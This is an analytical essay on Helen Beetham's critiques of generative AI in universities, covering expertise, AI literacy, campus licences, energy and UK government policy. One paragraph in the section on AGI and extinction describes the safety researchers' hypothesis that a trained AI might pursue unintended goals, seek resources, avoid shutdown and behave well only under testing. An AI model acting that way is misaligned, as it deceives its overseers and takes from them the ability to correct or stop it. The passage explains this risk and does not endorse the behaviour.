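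As evidence of the hidden labour, Beetham quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that AI labs were hiring thousands of programmers, doctors and lawyers to write answers by hand. She also cites Meta's acquisition of the data-work company Scale AI, though Meta bought only 49% of it. She takes the spending as a sign that models are failing to improve by other means, but companies would also pay for expert answers if training on them worked very well.

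She adds that AI can make experts, even programmers, less productive. The best test from that time is a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *METR measuring the impact of early 2025 AI* explains that 16 developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them time, but according to METR (2026), it made them about 20% slower.

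METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but does not trust the results. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task is less informative than it was. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

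Faster coding does not necessarily produce more finished software. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million automated workflows, the runs that build and test code. Activity rose 59%, but for the median team it fell 7% on the main branch, the shared version from which software normally goes to users. The same article describes a Harvard study of 78 workers who used AI outside their own field. They brainstormed as well as the experts, but those furthest from the field did 13% worse at carrying out the work.

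Better evidence for Beetham's concern about learning comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers gave software engineers a task with an unfamiliar code library, Scientific American reports. Those with AI help were slightly faster, though the difference could have been chance, and scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) used US payroll records to study junior jobs and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study could not rule out every other reason firms might hire fewer young people, but this is the pattern Beetham expected.

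Beetham worries most about who gets to be an expert. She thinks elite universities will do well, because someone has to supply new knowledge to the AI systems. But "mass expertise", her term for most people's hope of becoming qualified at something and living better for it, would lose its economic basis.

### Whether AI has to fail

The essay begins by declaring that progress had stalled. Beetham lists disappointing models and says that developers were running out of data and that scale would not help. She had a real finding behind her. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's prediction error, L, falls very slowly as the computing power used in training, C, increases:

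L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the error takes about 2²⁰ times as much computing power, or roughly a million times. But a small gain in predicting text can make a model much more capable, and developers have since found other ways to improve models. The mathematics and physics results show that the forecast was wrong.

Models do less well at ordinary professional work. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from its own research, and no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to stick with their first attempt, had trouble identifying the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work, all of which Dreyfus would have recognised as failures of judgement.

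Some of Beetham's arguments need AI to work badly, while others need it to work well enough to replace people.

| Claim | What it needs | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are too often false | AI that works badly | Weaker |
| Models only imitate reasoning | AI that works badly | Weaker |
| AI slows experts down | AI that works badly | Weaker |
| Employers hire fewer juniors | AI that can do some of their work | Stronger |
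| Professions pay to use their own knowledge | AI worth paying for | Stronger |
| Degrees lose their economic value | AI that does much expert work | Stronger |
| Students miss practice at explaining | Students who hand over the work | Much the same, with more temptation |

Beetham's claims that AI progress has stalled and that AI threatens mass expertise can both be true for a while. An employer may replace trainees with a worse AI service because it is cheaper, and notice the problem only when it runs short of senior staff. But if AI stayed as poor as the essay says, employers would have good reason to go back to training people. The threat to mass expertise is therefore more serious if Beetham was wrong about stalled progress.

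### Energy, investment and lock-in

Beetham's critique includes the energy that generative AI uses, and she notes that reasoning models use more of it for each question. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the total to more than double by 2030. Long tasks by AI agents use far more electricity than individual questions, which can use very little. Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, so a hundred of them would run a 10-watt bulb for less than two and a half hours. A student who gives up chatbots therefore saves little electricity, and a university has more influence through what it buys and builds.

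Beetham argues that betting on AI can help the bet succeed. Investors need organisations to move their work onto AI systems before the spending can pay off, so education leaders who insist on adoption help to create the market on which the investors are relying. A university that cuts its tutors and lets its own systems decay may have no alternative to its supplier five years later, whether the product is good or poor, and by then the decision will look farsighted.

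Beetham also claims that the financiers know AI cannot make a normal profit until this happens, but she gives no evidence of what they know. She cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that generative AI might raise productivity by less than 0.55% over a decade. That forecast depended on which tasks AI could do profitably, so it needs revising as the models improve. Belshaw's *Taking seriously the noise and free-floating anxiety* quotes an older post in which Beetham predicted that if returns faltered, the industry would find another story to "keep driving capital towards the biggest platforms".

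### AGI and extinction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Beetham calls it "always just over the horizon". In the 2025 essay, she argues that the industry uses the promise of AGI to excuse what AI does now, by asking people to put up with present harms for the sake of the future system. She lists the changing predictions of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who by her account moved AGI's arrival from within a year to 2029.

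She argues that AGI will not arrive because it is impossible in principle, nobody can afford it, and current techniques cannot reach it. These are separate claims, and the people she cites don't always support them. She names François Chollet among those who think AGI impossible, but in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build it. In an AAAI survey that year, most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough, but this doesn't rule out other approaches. Altman had also promised faster scientific discovery, and AI has now sped up discovery in mathematics. The moral argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible, because even if a promised benefit arrives, someone has to justify who bears the burden in the meantime.

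Beetham has written little about AI safety research. She discusses extinction mainly in *Gods, slaves and playmates*, from early 2024, which treats the hope of a machine god and the fear of a machine monster as parts of one fantasy about power. In her account, the god story is aimed at investors and corporate clients, while the monster story, which she associates with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, is meant to get governments to regulate, or hold back from regulating, in ways that suit the big American companies. She accepts that some of the men who tell these stories may believe them, and finds it alarming that AI executives treat extinction as "a manageable operating risk".

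The same essay warns against treating chatbots as people, and argues that companies make them seem human to keep people using them. Downes, in a note also titled *Gods, slaves and playmates*, found this motive entirely plausible. But he asked why a machine could not have a mind if nobody can say what a mind needs beyond an embodied brain.

The safety researchers' case does not depend on machines having minds in that sense. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a system may learn to score well while pursuing something its developers did not want. If it can also plan, it might try to gain resources and avoid shutdown because both help with almost any goal, and it might behave well in tests for the same reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should stop the development of superintelligence, a policy that would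 not suit the largest AI companies. Beetham's essay counts the philosopher Toby Ord among AI's "true believers", although in *The Precipice* (2020) he estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Concern about it often goes with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Beetham describes longtermism as the belief that suffering today matters very little, and links it with the wish to escape death. Neither is part of the definition, but Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, argues that in practice longtermism encourages people to play down the present harms of AI, including its environmental damage.

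The best direct evidence is against the claim that warnings of catastrophic AI risk distract from present harms, at least for public opinion. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and immediate harms remained their greater concern. The experiments could not show how such warnings affect research funding or ministers' time. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) described a public that had stopped discussing catastrophic risk. By its account, people had started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and had not turned their attention to its present harms.

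### Resisting AI or steering it

Dan McQuillan, Beetham's first podcast guest, thinks universities should refuse AI. In *The role of the University is to resist AI* (2025), he uses the social critic Ivan Illich's distinction between tools that help people act for themselves and tools that make them dependent, and puts AI in the second group. He wants staff, students and communities to decide together which technologies they need, and to reduce their dependence on large-scale computing. If the harm comes from the industry's purpose, individuals can't remove it by using AI carefully. The difficulty is what to do about students who will keep using AI anyway.

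Mark Carrigan, a sociologist at the University of Manchester, would rather guide the use of AI. In *Generative AI for Academics* (2024), he recommends using it to develop ideas in dialogue and warns against using it to produce more papers. Academics can act on this advice now, but it does less to address who owns the systems, and a university that rewards academics for the number of papers they publish may not leave them much time for dialogue.

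Beetham's proposals fall between these positions, regardless of what she says about middle ground in the essay. Two months earlier, she had published a list of ways to repurpose AI for learning, which Carrigan (2025) called "excellent" in *An agenda for repurposing AI in higher education*. In the essay, she condemns AI "in its current" commercial form, which is consistent with Downes's reply that the fault may lie with hyper-capitalism.

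Downes had complained that another of Beetham's posts needed more recommendations and less dislike of the people who build AI. In *After Expertise*, she recommends that universities keep training real experts, protect archives and some ways of working from generated content, regulate AI for the wellbeing of staff and students, and agree with students to value the process of learning over performance. She admits that the last recommendation means slower teaching and more staff time for students' unfinished ideas. Her essay also notes that universities are making people redundant, and they would have to find the extra time while doing so.

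## AI literacy, campus licences and government policy, 2025–2026

Universities, governments and AI companies now offer many short courses in AI literacy, the knowledge and skills that people supposedly need to use and judge AI. Such a course costs much less than the extra teaching time Beetham wanted. She distrusts much of what is called AI literacy.

### Who AI literacy makes responsible

Beetham told Pondering AI that the AI frameworks she had seen were full of good words such as "ethical", "responsible" and "critical". As with the Russell Group's principles, she doubted that individuals could live up to them, now that companies were adding AI to the search engines and email that everyone already used. At the time she was in a dispute with a platform she had used for years, because she wanted to turn off its AI features and get a guarantee that it would not train future models on her data.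 After many emails, she didn't expect to succeed. More AI literacy would hardly have helped her, since she needed a better contract or a law.

In *How the right to education is undermined by AI*, Beetham made the same objection to UNESCO's AI competency frameworks for teachers and students. She called their aims worthy, but thought people could achieve them only with AI systems that were safe, reliable and not exploitative. She also thought that treating the aims as individual competences frees the companies that released the products from responsibility.

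She also thinks that AI training helps to sell AI, because the public pays for teaching that brings the companies customers. In the interview, she doubted that employers were really demanding "AI-ready" graduates. She said some had started recruiting through days of teamwork so that applicants couldn't rely on AI. She didn't cite a survey, but in Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 Work Trend Index, 66% of business leaders said they wouldn't hire someone without AI skills. That figure calls for some caution because Microsoft sells AI and owns LinkedIn, which sells training. Their interest in the result also fits Beetham's suspicion that the pressure comes from companies selling AI.

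Miriam Reynoldson, a learning designer in Australia, made a similar criticism in *Against AI literacy* (2025). But teaching people about a faulty product needn't excuse its maker. Drivers take a test, and the law still requires manufacturers to fit working brakes. Students are better off knowing that chatbot answers can be wrong, even if they can't change the chatbot. The criticism is strongest against a university that teaches AI literacy and does nothing else.

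### What students would learn instead

Beetham described an alternative on 10 April 2025, in a webinar for people who teach and support students at South African universities. According to Universities South Africa's *Who owns AI?* (2025), she wanted them to ask who owns the tools, what values their designers built in, who profits and who pays. Students would also learn some history and look at the low-paid data work behind the products. Participants discussed practical steps, such as pressing suppliers for transparency and keeping people in charge of automated decisions.

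In a 2023 podcast, The Tao of WAO's *Lenses of Literacies*, Beetham explained how a class might get from a piece of software to these larger questions. People usually begin by asking whether a tool works for them. They can then ask what they could make with it, then how it looks to someone who doesn't use it, someone who builds it and someone who profits from it. She thought the last steps were the most important and the hardest, because they require so many kinds of knowledge.

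Suppose journalism students ask a chatbot to summarise a recorded council meeting. They could first check the summary against the recording. They might then plan something more useful, such as a searchable record of how each councillor voted. Finally, they would think about the resident whose objection the chatbot left out, the data worker who rated summaries during its training, and the company that now holds the recording.

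Students could also practise checking Beetham's own figures. She told the webinar that more than 75% of regular ChatGPT users were men. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified users by first name and found that by July 2025 slightly more than half had typically feminine names. According to Universities South Africa, Beetham also cited data showing that data centres in countries like Ireland used more power than all households. Ireland's Central Statistics Office put data centres at 21% of metered electricity in 2023, urban homes at 18% and rural homes at 10%, so data centres used more than urban homes but less than all homes combined. A course about power and ownership would still have to teach the ordinary data skills needed to check such claims.

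Others would rather teach students to use AI within their own subject, as the University of Surrey does. An engineering student might have a chatbot calculate the load on a beam, then check the units and work out a simpler case by hand to see whether the answer is plausible. A general AI course can't teach this well, because the check depends on knowing engineering. Beetham has good reason to like this method, since she has long argued for teaching digital skills through real tasks in a discipline. But she would probably worry that departments would start to assume everyone uses AI. A lecturer could avoid this by letting students check a flawed printed solution instead of a chatbot's answer.

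Doug Belshaw's position is close to Beetham's. In *Literacy practices*, he denies that people become literate by crossing a threshold, and describes literacy as belonging to "a community of literate enquirers". In Downes's summary of this view, ethical considerations are part of being literate in a community. A chemistry department could then decide together what counts as acceptable use, so that students wouldn't have to decide alone, though it still couldn't inspect a commercial model.

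In July 2025, Beetham and Belshaw discussed whether "AI literacy" was a useful term and found no simple answer. They also talked about the need for playful as well as critical spaces. Belshaw continues to work on what he calls "AI literacies". Beetham's reservation is partly about what institutions do with such ideas. In the 2023 podcast, she said institutions tend to turn them into boxes to tick, when people need time for slow, detailed conversations with colleagues and students.

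### Campus licences

In 2025 some universities bought campus licences, which are contracts to give their staff or students a company's chatbot. In February, California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The initial contract was for 18 months, and the New York Times later reported the price as $16.9 million. That is about $1.80 per person per month, compared with $20 for an individual ChatGPT Plus subscription at the time. In September, the University of Oxford became the first UK university to offer ChatGPT Edu to all staff and students, after a year-long pilot with about 750 people.

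The universities' main reasons were equal access, security and training. A student who can't afford a subscription gets the same tool as one who can. OpenAI doesn't train its models on ChatGPT Edu conversations by default, so staff who paste in unpublished research have more protection than they would with a personal account. Training people is also easier when they all have the same software.

Beetham's 2025 essays discuss AI in universities generally and don't mention these two contracts, but much of what she says applies to them. *After Expertise* describes how AI also reaches universities through software they already have. The systems where lecturers post materials and collect assignments can now generate slides and assignments, and other products provide feedback. Students then turn to chatbots because they are afraid of falling behind. Beetham imagines the students' and tutors' systems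 eventually reading each other's work without any human involvement. Someone has to decide to buy a campus licence, and others can oppose that decision, but a new AI feature may appear in a software update without one.

Beetham also objects that AI companies take scholarly work and sell it back to universities at high prices. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to data for an initial fee of $10 million. Universities had often already paid the salaries of the academics who wrote the articles.

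In the right-to-education essay, Beetham advises refusing "partnerships with or investments in the AI industry". Buying a licence isn't necessarily a partnership, but California State and Oxford both went further. California State set up a workforce board with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies. Oxford had begun a five-year collaboration with OpenAI in March 2025, which included research funding. Beetham told Pondering AI that she thought universities could work with smaller open models without such partnerships.

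She said in the same interview that investment in AI comes partly at the expense of investment in teachers. California State's contract cost about $11.3 million a year. If a lecturer costs $120,000 a year with benefits, that would pay for 94 lecturers, or about one for every 4,900 students. Those lecturers could do a lot for the students they taught, but most students would never meet one. The licence would affect teaching more if it led the university to hire fewer teachers later.

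The security argument for a campus licence is hard to reject on Beetham's own principles. If institutions rather than individuals should be responsible, they should use their bargaining power to get better terms than any student could. Beetham compared AI with social media. Universities couldn't stop students from using social media elsewhere, but they could create spaces free from harassment and data exploitation, and she wanted them to do the same with AI. A strict contract could help them do so. The argument for equal access is weaker, because a licence does nothing for students who don't want to use a chatbot. A university could meet both needs by buying the licence and forbidding lecturers to require its use.

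### Education as a human right

Beetham published *How the right to education is undermined by AI* in May 2025, separately from the piece she submitted in response to UNESCO's call for short essays on AI and the future of education. She begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to education. Later treaties add that education should fully develop each person's personality and abilities, prepare them to take part in a free society, and promote friendship between nations and groups.

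Beetham concludes that education is a responsibility of democratic public bodies, even if private companies provide some of it. She sees it as more than a service that individuals buy and can complain about. In her view, it must give young people what their society values while leaving them free to resist those values and change the society. A chatbot could therefore help a student pass an exam and still fail to support the right to education as she defines it.

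She describes three threats to this right. Schools and colleges use predictive systems to collect data on students and make decisions about them that nobody has to justify. AI companies capture educational content and replace relationships with teachers. The story of an "AI future" leads education systems to prepare young people for insecure work under close automated supervision. She also lists, as harms, damage to minority languages, strain on power and water supplies, and military attacks on schools and universities in Gaza, where she says AI supported the bombing.

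The list is so broad that it is difficult to use. A university can decide not to run a predictive system, but its choice of chatbot has little effect on a war. Some details are also wrong. Beetham writes that OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth as much as Africa's annual GDP, which was somewhat under $3 trillion. This was roughly true of Nvidia and Microsoft, but investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

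There is good experimental evidence for one of the central harms, reduced learning, though it depends on the design of the tool. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help. They did 127% better in practice, but about the same in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

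Beetham wants enforceable law. She cites a 2022 report for the Council of Europe that called for robust regulation before AI tools enter classrooms, and for protection against making children research subjects simply because they go to school. She also cites a UN agreement that companies should assess how their products affect human rights throughout the products' lives. Her claim that nobody has done any of this is too strong, because since February 2025 the EU has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and universities, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. She is right that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics isn't binding.

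### Repurpose, rebuild, refuse

The essay ends with three groups of responses. Under "repurpose", Beetham lists uses of AI that she would accept or encourage. The projects in the second column below illustrate how a university might carry them out.

| Beetham's proposal | A possible project |
|---|---|
| Develop small models with open data, under public or community ownership | A Gaelic transcription tool that a university runs with local speakers |
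| Teach about AI's harms and context as well as its uses | A geography module on where companies build data centres |
| Set activities with and without AI that reveal its weaknesses | Students ask a chatbot for sources on a local event and try to find each one |
| Support data projects for groups that dominant systems neglect | A disability group decides who may use recordings of its members |
| Research AI's long-term effects independently | A study that follows students from first year to graduation |
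| Use AI for slow study | A seminar that spends an hour on one machine-translated paragraph |

In all these projects she wants teachers to describe exactly how a model produces its output and what people contribute, and to avoid talking about the model as a person. "Rebuild" covers work that doesn't use AI, such as live writing, debate, hands-on making and offline archives. "Refuse" includes harmful systems, data collection that doesn't help learners, and new working practices that would leave staff overworked or less skilled.

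The proposals can conflict. Students need access to a chatbot to look for its weaknesses, and without a campus licence many will use personal accounts with worse privacy terms. Community projects may also build on an open model that a large company trained, so refusing partnerships won't make a university fully independent of the industry.

A high-school teacher who commented on the essay thought that language models fitted all too well into schools that already treated learning as a product. Beetham calls a similar idea "pre-automation". She told Pondering AI that universities had made education easier to automate before chatbots arrived by standardising and measuring teaching, dividing it into parts and outsourcing some of them, and deciding that only formal academic English counted.

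### The UK government's plans

Beetham was writing about Labour's AI policy within a week of the party's election win in July 2024. In *Chips with everything*, Beetham examined a forecast from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that had advised Keir Starmer, that AI in schools would raise national attainment and GDP by 6%. By Beetham's account, the institute averaged the benefits in 14 reviews of older educational technology, then multiplied the result by an effect on lifetime earnings from a single study of pupils who took their GCSEs in 2001. This assumes that the new tools will work as well as the old ones, and that better grades are worth as much when everybody has them, though some of their value comes from doing better than other applicants.

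The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* followed on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, made 50 recommendations, and ministers accepted them. In its press release, the government promised more jobs and investment, better public services and less administration for teachers. Jisc's *Welcoming the Government's new AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) called the plan "a fantastic start".

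Beetham, who had long worked with Jisc, disagreed. Her fullest reply, *Marking the Government's homework on public sector AI*, came after the government had signed memoranda of understanding with Google and OpenAI in July 2025. She pointed out that Google was to train public workers while moving public systems to its own cloud service. OpenAI was to help develop "sovereign" solutions in justice, defence, security and education technology. Beetham thought a country gained little sovereignty by depending more on American companies, and she worried about what would happen to the public's data. Such memoranda normally record intentions, so their effects depend largely on the contracts that follow.

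She preferred public digital infrastructure, with open governance and a say for the people whom commercial systems serve worst. She was also sceptical about job creation. In its announcement, the government had linked £14 billion of investment by three companies to 13,250 jobs, or about £1 million per job. Beetham cited a £2 billion data centre in Oxfordshire with 100 promised permanent jobs, or £20 million per job. Both figures may be right, because the larger total can include construction and other work, but few people work in a data centre once it is running.

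For schools, the government announced a £187 million skills programme. Beetham calculated that its main strand for secondary schools, £24 million to reach a million students over three years, came to £8 per student per year. That might pay for an online course or part of a visiting speaker's fee, but not for the long discussions she had in mind. About £145 million would go to scholarships in AI and related fields at a small number of leading universities. She thought the scheme would do little to help ordinary teachers, and that a programme modelled on one run by the intelligence agency GCHQ was unlikely to teach a critical approach.

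Beetham also criticised automated marking. The Department for Education had hired Faculty AI, a British company that also works in defence, to test it and to build a store of curriculum documents and anonymised pupil work for developers. In August 2024, the department said that giving a model this kind of material had raised its accuracy from 67% to 92%. Beetham replied that Faculty "has marked nobody's homework" and had tried to generate feedback only for a few synthetic examples of student work.

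She argued that earlier governments had created much of the marking by introducing tests and progress reports between 2010 and 2014. If a teacher spends four minutes marking each of 30 test papers, software that halves the time saves one hour, while dropping an unnecessary test saves two hours.

The evidence is better for lesson planning, another use the government favours. The Education Endowment Foundation ran a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. Those who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time on planning, a saving of about 25 minutes a week, and a panel found no difference in the quality of the lesson materials it compared. Beetham questions who benefits from such savings. She told Pondering AI that in nearly 30 years of educational technology, she had rarely seen promises to save teachers' time lead to anything except pressure to get more students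 through more quickly.
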